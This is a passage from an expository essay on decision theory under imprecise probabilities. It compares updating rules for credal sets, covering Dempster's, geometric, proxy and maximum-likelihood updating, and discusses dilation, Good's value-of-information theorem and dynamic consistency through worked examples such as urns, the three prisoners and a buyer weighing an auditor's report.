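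A low threshold may keep the buyer acting. To lower the buyer's probability to 0.6 with a source whose accuracy could be anything from 1 − r to r, the sender relies on a member of the set that gives the report at most 3/11 of the highest likelihood. Any ρ above about 0.27 removes that member. For prisoner A, a threshold of one half changes nothing. A guard who never names B when he has a choice still says "B" a third of the time, half as often as a guard who always names B when he can, so A's interval remains 0 to 1/2. With the six colours, no threshold helps, because the hypothesis that stops the buyer fits the evidence best.

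### Is likelihood a good reason to discard?

Kovach argues for threshold rules using the example of Kate, a saver who asks three experts whether the economy will grow. They give probabilities of 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12 that it won't. She then learns that it won't grow. Under member-by-member updating, Kate still trusts the first expert as much as the third. Under maximum-likelihood updating, she listens only to the third, although the second did nearly as well. With a threshold of ρ = 1/2, she drops only the first, which seems the most sensible of the three results.

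Discarding poor predictors also prevents belief inertia. For the coin of unknown bias that landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, a threshold of one tenth narrows the interval for heads on the next toss from 0–1 to about 0.47–0.53. It removes the members of the set whose predictions stayed far from one half despite the evidence, because they gave the record a tiny probability. *Learning by Ignoring the Most Wrong* also restores learning with a small change to the updating rule, but the new rule meets only a weaker standard of coherence.

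The same coin shows why maximum likelihood is too extreme. After a single toss that lands heads, the hypothesis that best predicts the result is that the coin always lands heads, so the agent becomes certain that the next toss will land heads. With a threshold of one tenth, its interval for heads is instead 0.1 to 1.

Another problem is that the order of the evidence can matter. Suppose one adviser gave probability 0.8 to a first piece of news and 0.1 to a second, while another adviser gave 0.7 and 0.9. A maximum-likelihood agent who hears the news one piece at a time drops the second adviser after the first piece and keeps the one who did badly on the second. If it had heard both pieces together, it would have compared the products, 0.08 and 0.63, and kept the second adviser. Someone who controls the order can therefore influence which members of the set the agent keeps. Kovach finds that,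 among threshold rules, only member-by-member updating is sure to avoid such effects when the agent discards members for good. An agent could also avoid them by keeping its original set and testing it against all the evidence so far each time.

The case for discarding members of the set also depends on what they represent. If they are hypotheses about something with a definite answer, such as an auditor's accuracy, evidence can count against some of them. If the set is indeterminate in Levi's sense, its members are all permissible ways to evaluate a bet, and it is less clear why predicting one event badly should disqualify any of them. The buyer's set seems to merit some discarding, since an auditor who is usually right is a better explanation of a correct-looking report than one who is usually wrong. But a good fit is a weak reason to believe a hypothesis that was chosen to fit, as the six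 colours show.

### Dempster's rule, the geometric rule and proxy updating

Some credal sets have a simpler description, in which the agent puts weights on groups of possibilities and has no view on how each weight divides within its group. Statisticians call this model a belief function. In the three-prisoners problem, the agent puts weight 1/3 on "A has the pardon, and the guard says B or C", 1/3 on "B has it, and the guard says C" and 1/3 on "C has it, and the guard says B". Three updating rules treat these groups differently when the guard says "B":

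- Dempster's rule, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, removes the possibilities that the evidence excludes but lets whatever remains of a group keep the group's full weight. A's group keeps 1/3, as does C's, so A's chance is 1/2.
- The geometric rule, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed in 1977, drops every group that the evidence partly excludes. A's group disappears, so his chance is 0.
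- Proxy updating, which Gul and Pesendorfer introduced, reduces a group's weight in proportion to the possibilities it loses. A's group keeps half its weight, 1/6, against 1/3 for C's, so A's chance stays at 1/3.

In each case the agent rescales the remaining weights so they add up to 1. Shishkin and Ortoleva note that Dempster's rule gives the same result as maximum-likelihood updating if the credal set contains every probability function consistent with a convex capacity. Convex capacities are a class of lower probabilities that includes belief functions.

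Gong and Meng also apply the first two rules to an invented poll before the 2016 American election. Of those polled, 40 per cent state both their party and their preferred candidate, 20 per cent only their party, 20 per cent only their candidate, and 20 per cent neither. The answers are evenly split, so the probability that a voter supports Clinton is between 0.30 and 0.70. The table shows the intervals after the agent learns the voter's party, along with the results for the prisoner and six-colour examples. The intervals for proxy updating and for the six colours follow from the published formulas.

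| Rule | A has the pardon (1/3 before) | Supplier is reliable, six colours (0.90 before) | Voter supports Clinton (0.30 to 0.70 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member-by-member | 0 to 1/2 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Dempster's | 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| Geometric | 0 | 1 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Proxy | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.30 to 0.70 |

Each entry is the same whichever name, colour or party the agent learns. Dempster's rule and the geometric rule both expose the agent to sure loss in the first two examples, but in opposite directions.

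### What Gong and Meng prove

Gong and Meng compare member-by-member updating, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule for Choquet capacities of order 2. These are lower probabilities for which L(A or B) + L(A and B) is always at least L(A) + L(B), and the credal set must contain every probability function consistent with them. As long as each rule is defined for the evidence, they prove that:

- Member-by-member updating never causes sure loss, and never contracts an interval (the opposite of dilating it).
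- Its intervals always contain those of the other two rules. If an event dilates under either of the others, it therefore also dilates under member-by-member updating.
- If Dempster's rule moves an event's interval entirely above the old one whatever the agent observes, and the geometric rule moves it entirely below, or the reverse, the event strictly dilates under member-by-member updating.
- If a partition with two observations dilates an event under Dempster's rule, it contracts the event under the geometric rule, and the reverse.
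- If an event's interval is 0 to 1 and the evidence has a lower probability above zero, neither member-by-member updating nor the geometric rule can narrow it. Dempster's rule sometimes can.

In the poll, Dempster's rule slightly widens the interval for Clinton, while the geometric rule narrows it. The pattern reverses if more people answer. If 48 per cent answer both questions, 24 per cent only the party, 24 per cent only the candidate and 4 per cent neither, the interval is 0.36 to 0.64 before the agent learns the party. Afterwards it is 0.375 to 0.625 under Dempster's rule and 0.33 to 0.67 under the geometric rule.

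A source with one unknown accuracy does not satisfy these conditions. If the buyer applies the two formulas anyway to a source with an accuracy between 0.2 and 0.8, Dempster's rule gives 0.89 to 0.97 and the geometric rule gives 0.69 to 0.92. Both intervals contain 0.90, so both rules dilate, which the theorem excludes for capacities of order 2. Dempster's rule also no longer agrees with maximum-likelihood updating, which gives exactly 0.97.

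Gong and Meng observe that two modest requirements, avoiding sure loss and being able to learn from complete ignorance, eliminate all three rules. They think how serious each fault is depends on what the probabilities are used for. If an interval is an estimate, dilation is troubling because the purpose of collecting data is to narrow the interval. If its ends are prices at which the agent will bet, sure loss is unacceptable, whereas dilation only keeps the agent out of some bets. That is less reassuring if the agent has a bad default, since staying out of a bet leaves it with that default.

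They also show that the choice of rule sometimes doesn't matter. If prisoner A could exchange fates with C after hearing "B", he should do so under all three rules. Even member-by-member updating gives A at most a 1/2 chance of surviving and C at least a 1/2 chance.

### How far proxy updating helps

Gul and Pesendorfer designed their rule so that "not all news can be bad news". If an agent's worst-case value for a bet would be at most some amount after every possible observation, it is at most that amount now. So an agent that would act now would still act after at least one possible observation, and a sender can't be certain of stopping it. Strict dilation can't happen under this rule, because it would lower the lower probability after every observation.

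Proxy updating can still use ambiguous evidence. In another of their examples, a first ball is red or green with equal probability, and its colour determines which of two urns the second ball comes from. Each urn holds twelve balls. The urn used after a red ball has at least four red and two green balls, and the urn used after a green ball has at least four green and two red. Member-by-member updating gives a probability of 1/3 to 5/6 that the first ball was red if the second is red, and 1/6 to 2/3 if the second is green. Proxy updating in effect divides the six unknown balls in each urn equally between the colours, and gives 7/12 and 5/12. Whichever colour the second ball is, an agent with an acceptance threshold of 0.4 would bet that the first was red under proxy updating but not under member-by-member updating.

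Proxy updating also avoids sure loss. Gul and Pesendorfer show that it amounts to choosing a subset of the original credal set whose members all assign the same probability to each observation, then updating each member of that subset. The agent uses the same subset whatever it observes. Maximum-likelihood updating does not guarantee that the agent avoids sure loss, because it may use different members after different observations.

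Proxy updating can let an agent learn from a long record when the other rules do not. Suppose a source produces ones at a rate of either 1/3 or 2/3, but there is some fixed chance, however small, that its signals follow no known pattern. Member-by-member updating widens the probability interval for each rate, which approaches 0 to 1 as the record grows. Dempster's rule returns the agent to its original probability for each rate, whatever the record contains. Proxy updating makes the agent certain of the lower rate if fewer than about 42 per cent of the signals are ones, and of the higher rate if more than about 58 per cent are. Between those figures, the agent keeps its original opinion.

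However, Shishkin and Ortoleva point out that the formula applies only to belief functions, so it doesn't cover their source of unknown accuracy. Its results also depend on how the agent counts possibilities. Keeping A's chance at 1/3 is the same as assuming that the guard has no preference between naming B and naming C, which nothing in the story supports. If the guard can say "B" in English or French but has only one way to say "C", A's group contains three possibilities instead of two, and hearing "B" in either language raises A's chance to 0.4. Gul and Pesendorfer mention that other weightings satisfy all their conditions except the one that requires treating possibilities alike.

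Finally, every possible piece of news can raise the value an agent gives a bet, although not every piece can lower it. Suppose a bet pays if a fair coin lands heads and a ball from an unknown urn is blue, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is green. An agent that learns the colour before the toss values the bet like one on a fair coin, whichever colour it is. If the agent will learn both results together, it may value the bet less before learning either. A sender who wants the agent to accept the bet can therefore get it to do so by revealing the colour first.

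### Grading members by confidence

An agent could also trust some parts of its credal set more than others. In *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, Hill (2019) proposes that an agent should respond to new information by giving up the conditional beliefs it is least confident in and keeping the rest. Member-by-member and maximum-likelihood updating are special cases of this rule, which avoids their difficulties with complete ignorance. The rule also covers events to which the agent had given probability zero, such as a financial crisis.

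Such grading could help the buyer. The buyer might be certain that an auditor's accuracy is between 0.2 and 0.8, but fairly confident that it is between 0.4 and 0.6. If it uses the narrower range, its probability that the supplier is reliable widens only to 0.86–0.93. But the buyer now has to say how confident it is in each range and how much confidence a decision requires, and evidence too limited to determine a probability may not determine these either.

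The higher-order model of Hibshman and Weninger could also let the buyer keep acting. If the buyer spreads its confidence evenly over accuracies from 0.2 to 0.8, either report leaves its average probability at 0.9. But the even spread is an assumption about the source.

Doubt about the observation can also limit dilation. Caprio and Gong (2021), in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics*, extend Richard Jeffrey's rule for evidence that changes the probabilities of the possible observations without settling which one occurred. Suppose an agent glimpses the second of Walley's two tosses and becomes 60 per cent sure that it landed heads. Jeffrey's rule averages each member's probabilities conditional on heads and on tails, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The probability that the first toss landed heads then widens from 1/2 to only 0.4–0.6, instead of 0–1. Caprio and Gong base the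 weights on a mixture of the agent's earlier probabilities and observed frequencies, and give conditions under which the resulting set dilates, contracts or causes sure loss. An agent that clearly saw the coin land heads can't limit dilation this way, because it has no reason to give tails any weight.

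## Refusing or ignoring the evidence

An agent that expects a message to widen its probabilities could keep its updating rule and either refuse to hear the message or hear it and decide as if it hadn't. Both options seem bad, because an agent with a single probability function never does worse on average by looking at free evidence before it decides.

### Good's theorem

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that learning free evidence before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. His agent updates by conditioning and takes the action with the highest expected utility. It can first learn which observation in a partition occurs, and this evidence is free if learning it changes neither the available actions nor the value of their outcomes.

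*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds eight black marbles and two white, and urn Y holds two black and eight white. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The agent can decide whether to bet immediately or first learn which urn the coin selected.

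| | Expected value after learning X | Expected value after learning Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better of the two | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

An agent that decides at once takes the action with the better average, which is 1. If it learns the urn first, it takes the better action in each column and averages 1.1.

For the general proof, let v(a, E) be the expected utility of action a after observation E, and let a* be the best action without the evidence. Deciding at once is worth the average of v(a*, E) over the possible observations. Since a* is still available after every observation, the best action after E is worth at least v(a*, E). Averaging over the observations gives the theorem. Learning is strictly better if some observation with positive probability would make another action better than a*. The agent can still be unlucky, since learning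 Y lowers its expectation from 1 to 0.

The theorem has limits even for a single probability function. Good assumes that learning is free, but learning who the murderer is before reading a detective novel isn't, because it spoils the book. Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good also assumes the agent is certain it will update by conditioning. Suppose the agent fears that it will do the opposite of what it should, declining the bet after X and taking it after Y. If the probability of this is q, learning is worth 1.1 − 1.2q, so the agent should refuse to learn when q is above 1/12.

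### Paying not to be told

Now suppose the agent knows only that each urn holds ten marbles and that there are ten black and ten white in total. If the share of black marbles in X is b, the share in Y is 1 − b. The marble is black with probability 1/2 whatever b is, so the bet is worth 1 under every member of the credal set. The bet is worth 4b − 1 after the agent learns that the urn is X, and 3 − 4b after it learns that the urn is Y. Both values range from −1 to 3.

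A worst-case agent would decline the bet after either observation. If it foresees this, it assigns a value of 0 to observing first and 1 to deciding immediately, so it would pay any amount below 1 to avoid the observation. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld gave a similar example in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008). The patient who wondered about paying to avoid a blood test is in the same position.

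Good's proof fails here because the agent doesn't evaluate its later choices with the probability function it averages over. It judges the bet by b = 0 after X and by b = 1 after Y, but no member of the set has both values. So it gives up the bet in both cases, although every member prefers always betting to never betting.

Bradley and Steele imagine the set as a committee to show why its members need not agree to learn, even if Good's theorem is applied to each one separately. A member who thinks that all the black marbles are in X would like to learn which urn it is, but only in order to bet if it is X. The committee will decline that bet, so learning does this member no good.

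The same calculation applies to Bewley's agent if its default is not to bet. The agent knows that it will not bet after either observation, yet under every probability in its set, paying a small sum to bet at once has a higher expected value than observing first. If the agent already held the bet, it would keep it after either observation, so it would lose nothing by learning.

### How far this counts against imprecise belief

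Bradley and Steele set out three claims that can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, imprecise beliefs can be rational, and every plausible rule for choosing with such beliefs sometimes allows the payment. They keep the last two and weaken the first, so that a rule may permit an agent to refuse free evidence but must never require it to.

The worst-case rule fails this standard, but maximality passes. After learning the urn, an agent that uses maximality may either bet or decline, and it can't predict which it will do. For the member that puts all the black marbles in X, learning could therefore be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on the later choices. Paying δ to stay ignorant is worth 1 − δ. For a small δ, this is between the lowest and highest of those values, so the agent may either pay or learn.

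Maximality always permits the agent to learn. For any probability function in the set, the agent might respond to the evidence by always choosing the action with the highest expected utility under that function, once it is updated. By Good's theorem, this policy has at least as much expected utility under the original function as not learning. So there is no function in the set under which every way the agent might act after learning is worse than not learning. E-admissibility also always permits the agent to learn.

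Bradley and Steele doubt that any rule can do better. They cite a 1993 theorem by Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton, which they take to show that an agent with imprecise probabilities can't both rank every pair of options and always welcome free evidence.

Their defence depends on the agent's later choice being open. Bewley's agent settles that choice in advance by falling back on its default, so in the urn example it must refuse the evidence. The result therefore answers the objection that imprecise beliefs require an agent to stay ignorant, but it doesn't defend the unanimity rule with a default.

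### Policies that disregard the signal

In *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, Iskandar (2026) studies the worst-case rule in a setting from health economics, where analysts ask whether a trial is worth running before they recommend a treatment. A policy assigns an action to each possible signal. The value of a signal is the best average payoff that a policy can guarantee across the credal set, minus the best that a single action can guarantee without the signal.

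Iskandar proves that this value is never negative if the agent can choose a constant policy, one that takes the same action whatever the signal. The policy "always do a" guarantees the same amount as doing a without the signal, so the agent can't end up with a lower guarantee. If the agent has to act on the signal, the value can be negative.

In Iskandar's example, the signal and a hidden condition are each 0 or 1. Acting wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they differ, and refraining always yields 0. Each signal has probability 1/2, but the agent doesn't know whether the condition tends to match it, as with Walley's two tosses. A policy that acts after one signal and refrains after the other guarantees only −1/2, because it acts half the time and might lose every time it does. So the signal is worth −1/2 to an agent that must respond to it and 0 to one that may disregard it.

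In the urn example, the policy of always betting guarantees a payoff of 1, the same as betting at once. By Iskandar's measure, learning which urn it is therefore causes no loss, yet Bradley and Steele's worst-case agent pays to avoid learning it. That agent could still bet after either observation, but it no longer wants to once it has updated. A constant policy protects the agent only if the agent will carry it out, which is a question of dynamic consistency.

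A worst-case agent can also overvalue information. Suppose one action wins 1 in the first of two states and loses 1 in the second, another action does the reverse, and the agent knows nothing about which state is true. Either action guarantees only −1, while knowing the state guarantees 1, so the agent would pay up to 2 to know it. An agent with a single probability function would never pay more than 1. The worst-case agent would also pay at most 1 if it could choose between the actions by tossing a fair coin, since its expected payoff would then be 0 in either state.

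### Two games

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, defend ignoring some evidence as a policy. In their example, a doctor has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some districts, but the doctor has no idea which. Many doctors would ignore the address.

If the credal set contains every possible connection between address and disease, the best plan to make in advance under the worst-case rule is to treat every patient for the more probable disease, whatever their address. One member of the set makes the address irrelevant, and under that member no plan can do better. The plan does just as well under every other member, because its results don't depend on the connection.

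Suppose flu has probability 2/3 and the doctor wants to be right as often as possible. If she ignores the address, she is wrong a third of the time. If she updates member by member, the probability of flu widens to the interval from 0 to 1, so under the worst-case rule she picks a disease at random and is wrong half the time. Both error rates are the same under every member, so ignoring the address is better whatever the connection is.

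A companion paper, *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014), explains the conflict between the two answers with two games. An opponent chooses a probability function from the credal set, before the observation in the first game and after both sides have seen it in the second. The agent then acts, and the chosen function determines the chances of the event.

In the first urn game, the opponent distributes the marbles between the urns before a coin selects one. An agent that always bets gains 1 on average, whatever the distribution. In the second game, the coin selects an urn first, and the opponent then fills it with ten white marbles. The bet loses 1 every time, so the agent should decline. There are still ten marbles of each colour, but the probability of 1/2 was an average over both urns and doesn't apply to the selected one.

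Grünwald and Halpern prove that the plan with the best guarantee before the evidence arrives is an equilibrium strategy in the first game. In the second game, the equilibrium strategy is to update each member of the set and then apply the worst-case rule. The two games are the same if the set has only one member, because the opponent then has nothing to choose.

In the first game, ignoring the observation is a best plan if, for every probability the set gives the event, some member of the set assigns that probability and treats the event as independent of the observation. In the second game, the prior answer is best only if updating leads to the same answer, as when the lower end of the new interval is still above the acceptance threshold.

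Sometimes the best advance plan is neither to ignore the evidence nor to update each member of the set on it. Suppose a game show hides a car at random behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors that does not hide it. The contestant may then switch to the remaining door for a small fee.

| How the contestant decides | What the contestant does | Chance of winning the car |
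|---|---|---|
| Ignores which door the host opened | Stays, to save the fee | 1/3 |
| Updates member by member, then uses the worst-case rule | Switches slightly less than half the time, at random | About 1/2 |
| Follows the best plan made in advance | Always switches | 2/3 |

Ignoring does badly here because the host's choice can't be independent of where the car is.

A sender who controls only the messages is playing the first game. The drug company, for example, can't change whether the generic works, so the physician does better on average if she ignores its coded letter and keeps prescribing the generic. The second game fits better if the sender also decides which offers the agent gets. Suppose a bookmaker can see into the urns and offers the bet only when the selected urn is all white. An agent that ignores which urn was selected will lose every bet it gets. Grünwald and Halpern's argument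 for ignoring the observation assumes that the agent's payoffs don't depend on it, which isn't true with this bookmaker.

### The most precise estimate

Henry Kyburg's theory of probability, as Pedersen and Wheeler describe it, avoids dilation by selecting the most precise estimate that clearly applies. If the second of Walley's two tosses lands heads, Kyburg's agent still uses the exact 1/2 for a fair coin as its estimate for the first toss, rather than the interval from 0 to 1 for a toss whose partner landed heads.

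The preference applies when one interval contains the other. If neither does, Kyburg treats the estimates as conflicting and gives priority to the one based on more specific information. An agent that follows him therefore ignores evidence that only makes its estimate less precise, but uses evidence that conflicts with it. The drawback is that the agent does not always update by conditioning. Pedersen and Wheeler also mention an example of Seidenfeld's in which new information from a conflicting and rather contrived comparison class still makes the estimate less precise.

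### Telling a warning from noise

The buyer can use these ideas against a sender. Suppose the buyer would gain 2 from a reliable new supplier and lose 3 from an unreliable one, so the acceptance threshold is 0.6. With a 0.9 probability that the supplier is reliable, switching is worth 1.5 on average. If a source has accuracy a, switching only when it reports "reliable" is worth 2.1a − 0.3 on average. The table compares a buyer that ignores the source with one that updates member by member and follows the unanimity rule.

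| Accuracy of the source | Probability of reliability after "reliable" | Probability of reliability after "unreliable" | Average gain if the buyer updates | Average gain if it ignores the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.500 to 0.988 | 0.500 to 0.988 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.50 to 0.96 | 0.900 to 0.995 | 0.273 to 0.900 | 0.75 to 1.72 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.988 to 0.999 | 0.083 to 0.500 | 1.59 to 1.78 | 1.5 |

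A buyer that updates on the first source stays with its present supplier whatever the source reports. Before the report, switching was better than staying under every member of its set of probabilities. Ignoring the source and switching is therefore better than updating under every member. The same argument applies whenever all the possible messages would leave an agent at a default that it would otherwise have left.

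Ignoring the third source is a mistake under every member of the set of probabilities, because the buyer would then switch even after a credible report of "unreliable". The second source is harder to judge, because ignoring it gains 0.75 if its accuracy is 0.5 but loses about 0.22 if its accuracy is 0.96. A buyer who applies the worst-case rule to plans made in advance will ignore it, and so give up warnings from a source that may be very good.

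If the buyer ignores any source that might be worthless, ambiguity helps the new supplier instead of the present one. When an auditor's accuracy is between 0.90 and 0.99, the new supplier only has to raise enough doubt to lower the bottom of that range to 0.5. The buyer will then switch even if the auditor reports a problem. The new supplier could also publish an accurate audit in a code that the buyer can't read, and the buyer would ignore that too.

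Kyburg's policy is open to the same trick. The buyer would heed the third source's warning, because the interval from 0.083 to 0.500 excludes 0.9. It would ignore the second source's warning, because the interval from 0.273 to 0.900 contains 0.9. A small change in the buyer's doubts about a source can decide whether it heeds a warning. If the second source's lowest accuracy were 0.55 instead of 0.50, the interval would end at 0.88 and the buyer would heed that warning too.

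To recognise the first source as noise, the buyer needs to know which messages it could have received and what it would have done after each, but not how accurate the source is. Silence counts as a message. If the present supplier passes on bad reports and keeps quiet about good ones, the buyer might switch when it hears nothing, so a bad report could be a real warning. But the buyer can ignore what the supplier sends if the supplier would have found something discouraging to send in any case.

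When the buyer would act differently after different messages, it needs to know something about the source's accuracy. Following the source is better than ignoring it if the accuracy is above 6/7 and worse if it is below, so a range entirely above or entirely below 6/7 is enough. The buyer also needs to know whether the new supplier's offer depends on what the source reported, because the buyer's prior probability may not apply to offers that someone has selected.

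Past cases can supply some of this knowledge, but a few are not enough. Grünwald and Halpern consider an agent that starts with a uniform prior over the possible connections and updates it on each new case. Suppose tuberculosis has probability 0.45, there are two districts, and the doctor has seen one earlier patient, who came from the first district and had tuberculosis. By their formula, the probability that the next patient from that district has tuberculosis rises to 0.52, so a single case changes the doctor's diagnosis. They find that with small samples, an agent that learns this way can predict worse than one that ignores the address. With more data, it predicts almost as well in the worst case and much better in most others.

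## Keeping to a plan made before the evidence

An agent that plans to disregard a message needs to be dynamically consistent, meaning that after seeing the evidence it carries out the plan it judged best beforehand. An agent that has a single probability function and updates by conditioning is dynamically consistent if there are finitely many possible observations. An agent with a credal set may reverse its plan, and dilation can make it do so no matter what it learns.

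### Whole plans and fresh choices

Suppose a source will say either "A" or "not A", and is right with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives A a probability of exactly 1/2 and is considering the action with the 1/3 threshold, which gains 1 if A is true and loses 0.5 if not. There are two ways to set out this problem. In the normal form, the agent starts by picking a complete plan, with a response to every possible message. In the extensive form, which is a tree, the agent chooses after it receives the message.

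| Plan | Average gain if accuracy is 0.2 | If 0.5 | If 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act after either message | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Act only after "A" | −0.10 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| Act only after "not A" | 0.35 | 0.125 | −0.10 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the normal form, the worst-case rule selects "act after either message", which guarantees 0.25. The unanimity rule also selects this plan if the default is never to act, because no other plan beats the default under every member of the set. In the extensive form, the agent has already heard a message that widened its probability for A to 0.2–0.8, and under both rules it does not act. It therefore follows the plan in the last row, although before the message the plan in the first row was better under every member of its set.

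Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that dilation always produces a reversal of this kind (their Result 10). To see why, suppose the agent can pay L(A), its lower probability for A, for a ticket worth 1 if A is true. Before the evidence, the expected gain is p(A) − L(A), which is at least zero for every p in the agent's set, so Wasserman and Seidenfeld count the bet as acceptable. After an observation B, the lowest expected gain is L(A | B) − L(A). Under strict dilation this is negative for every B, so the agent rejects the bet whatever it observes.

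A single probability function can also cause such reversals, but only if there are infinitely many possible observations and the function violates countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive events must sum to the probability that one of them occurs. Dilation can cause them with only two observations. Many writers tolerate dilation but consider the reversals in the infinite case irrational. Pedersen and Wheeler object to this double standard, arguing that the verdict in both cases should depend on the agent's model of its uncertainty and on its decision rule. They also report that Seidenfeld blames the worst-case rule rather than dilation. His diagnosis has some merit, since an agent that uses maximality may either act or refrain after the message, so it can keep to its plan.

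Sometimes the agent can remove the later choice. Cheng mentions insurance policies and contingency clauses in home-purchase contracts, which people sign before they know what will happen. An agent that foresees its own change of mind could also program an algorithm to act for it, or delegate the decision. In the example, removing the choice would be worth any price below 0.25. An agent that can't bind itself has to change how it updates or which beliefs it starts with.

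### Updating to fit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, let a worst-case agent's plan determine which members of its credal set it keeps. They require that the chosen plan remain best after an observation, compared with the other available plans that have the same results if that observation does not occur. The largest updated set that meets this requirement comes from three steps:

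1. Find the members that, after the message, rate the planned act at least as highly as every alternative still open.
2. Note the lowest value that any of these members gives the planned act.
3. Keep every member of the original set that gives the planned act at least that value, and condition it on the message.

In the example, acting is at least as good as refraining if A has a probability of 1/3 or more after the message, and acting is worth 0 at exactly 1/3. The agent therefore keeps only the members that give A at least 1/3. Its interval for A after either message is then 1/3 to 0.8 instead of 0.2 to 0.8. Under the worst-case rule, acting ties with refraining, so the plan is still among the best options.

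Hanany and Klibanoff's requirement guarantees only a tie. They prove that no rule of this type can always preserve a strict preference for the plan. A unanimity agent that refrains by default would need a slightly smaller set, because it acts only for a strict improvement. Their theory allows smaller sets, but some are strange. For example, the agent could keep only an accuracy of 0.8 after "A" and only an accuracy of 0.2 after "not A", which would make it 80 per cent sure of A whichever message it heard. It would carry out its plan, but anyone who offered it further bets could inflict a sure loss on it.

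Even with the largest set, the agent drops accuracies below 1/3 after "A" and accuracies above 2/3 after "not A". It does this because keeping them would overturn the plan. The messages are not evidence against these accuracies, since each message had a probability of 1/2 under every member of the set. Hanany and Klibanoff suggest that, psychologically, their rules can be seen as rationalising earlier choices.

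The rules also make the agent care about outcomes that can no longer happen. In Hanany and Klibanoff's example, an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest red or yellow. The agent's probability for red lies between 1/4 and 5/12. Someone draws a ball and will say whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent will bet on black or on red. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins nothing in one version and 1 in the other, whichever bet it planned to make.

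Before hearing any evidence, the worst-case agent plans to bet on black in the first version, where black guarantees a 1/3 chance of winning and red only 1/4. In the second version, where yellow also wins, it plans to bet on red, because "red or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3 and "black or yellow" could be as low as 7/12. Once the agent hears "not yellow", the two versions offer identical bets. Member-by-member updating gives black a probability of 4/9 to 4/7 and red 3/7 to 5/9, so the agent bets on black in both versions and abandons its second plan. To keep both plans, Hanany and Klibanoff's agent uses a range for black of 1/2 to 4/7 in the first version and 4/9 to 1/2 in the second, so its beliefs after hearing "not yellow" depend on whether a yellow ball would have won.

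This violates consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Hanany and Klibanoff accept the violation because no consequentialist agent could follow both plans. They also prove that the updated set must sometimes depend on which options were available, including ones the agent did not choose. Suppose someone offers the agent in the earlier example 0.1 for refraining after either message. The agent still plans to act, but acting now has to be worth at least 0.1 after the message, so it keeps only the members of the set that give A a probability of 0.4 or more, and the offer changes its belief about A even though it turns the offer down.

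The rules are still usable despite these complications. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for computing the updated sets, and *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to other attitudes to ambiguity, including minimax regret.

### Enlarging the set at the start

The conflict also disappears if the agent's initial beliefs already include the pessimism it will have later. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) shows that a worst-case agent who updates member by member is dynamically consistent when its credal set is rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every probability function that combines one member's probabilities for the messages, a second member's probabilities for what follows "A", and a third member's for what follows "not A".

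The set in the example is not rectangular. A member with accuracy 0.2 gives A a probability of 0.2 after the message "A", and one with accuracy 0.8 gives A a probability of 0.2 after "not A". A function that combines the two gives A a probability of 0.2 after either message, and therefore 0.2 before any message. The opposite combination gives 0.8. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one gives A an initial interval of 0.2 to 0.8, whereas the original set gave it exactly 1/2.

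Before the message, the lowest expected value of always acting is now −0.2, so the agent plans not to act, and it keeps to that plan after the message. It has become consistent by giving up the action from the start. The agent is also easier to stop, because the shape of a rectangular set depends on what the agent expects to learn. A sender could stop the agent just by announcing that the message is coming.

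*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes the enlargement as adding experts to a panel until the set is rectangular. In the example, one of the new experts thinks A is only 20 per cent likely whatever the source reports. None of the original experts thought that, and it contradicts the only thing the agent knew exactly, that A had a probability of 1/2.

Epstein and Schneider can answer that the new members are not hypotheses. They distinguish the probability laws an agent thinks possible from the set it uses to evaluate its options, which also reflects how it reasons backwards from later choices. This is a fair account of what the larger set means, but it doesn't help an agent that would have gained by acting.

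They acknowledge that the method gives poor results in some cases. Suppose an Ellsberg urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and an agent's probability for blue lies between 1/6 and 1/2. The agent prefers a bet on "blue or green", which has a probability of exactly 2/3, to one on "red or green", whose probability could be as low as 1/2. If the agent will first learn whether the ball is green, making its set of probabilities rectangular turns red's exact 1/3 into a range from 0.20 to 0.56. The lowest probability of "blue or green" then drops to 4/9, and the agent's preference reverses. Its preference stays the same if it will first learn whether the ball is red, because its original set is already rectangular in that case.

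Epstein and Schneider think rectangular sets are natural when beliefs concern one step at a time. Suppose an agent thinks a price will rise each day with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and that this probability may vary from day to day. The probability of a rise could then be 0.4 after a rise and 0.6 after a fall, so a rectangular set should contain a function with those values. A source with one fixed but unknown accuracy is different because the agent knows that the same accuracy applies to both messages.

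The enlargement has also hurt receivers in models of persuasion. Cheng reports that Marieke Pahlke made a receiver consistent by in effect enlarging its set to a rectangular one, and that the sender could then gain as much from ambiguity as it does against an inconsistent receiver. On sets that are already rectangular, Hanany and Klibanoff's largest-set rule gives the same result as member-by-member updating, so the two approaches differ only where there is a conflict to resolve.

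### Carrying the other branch along

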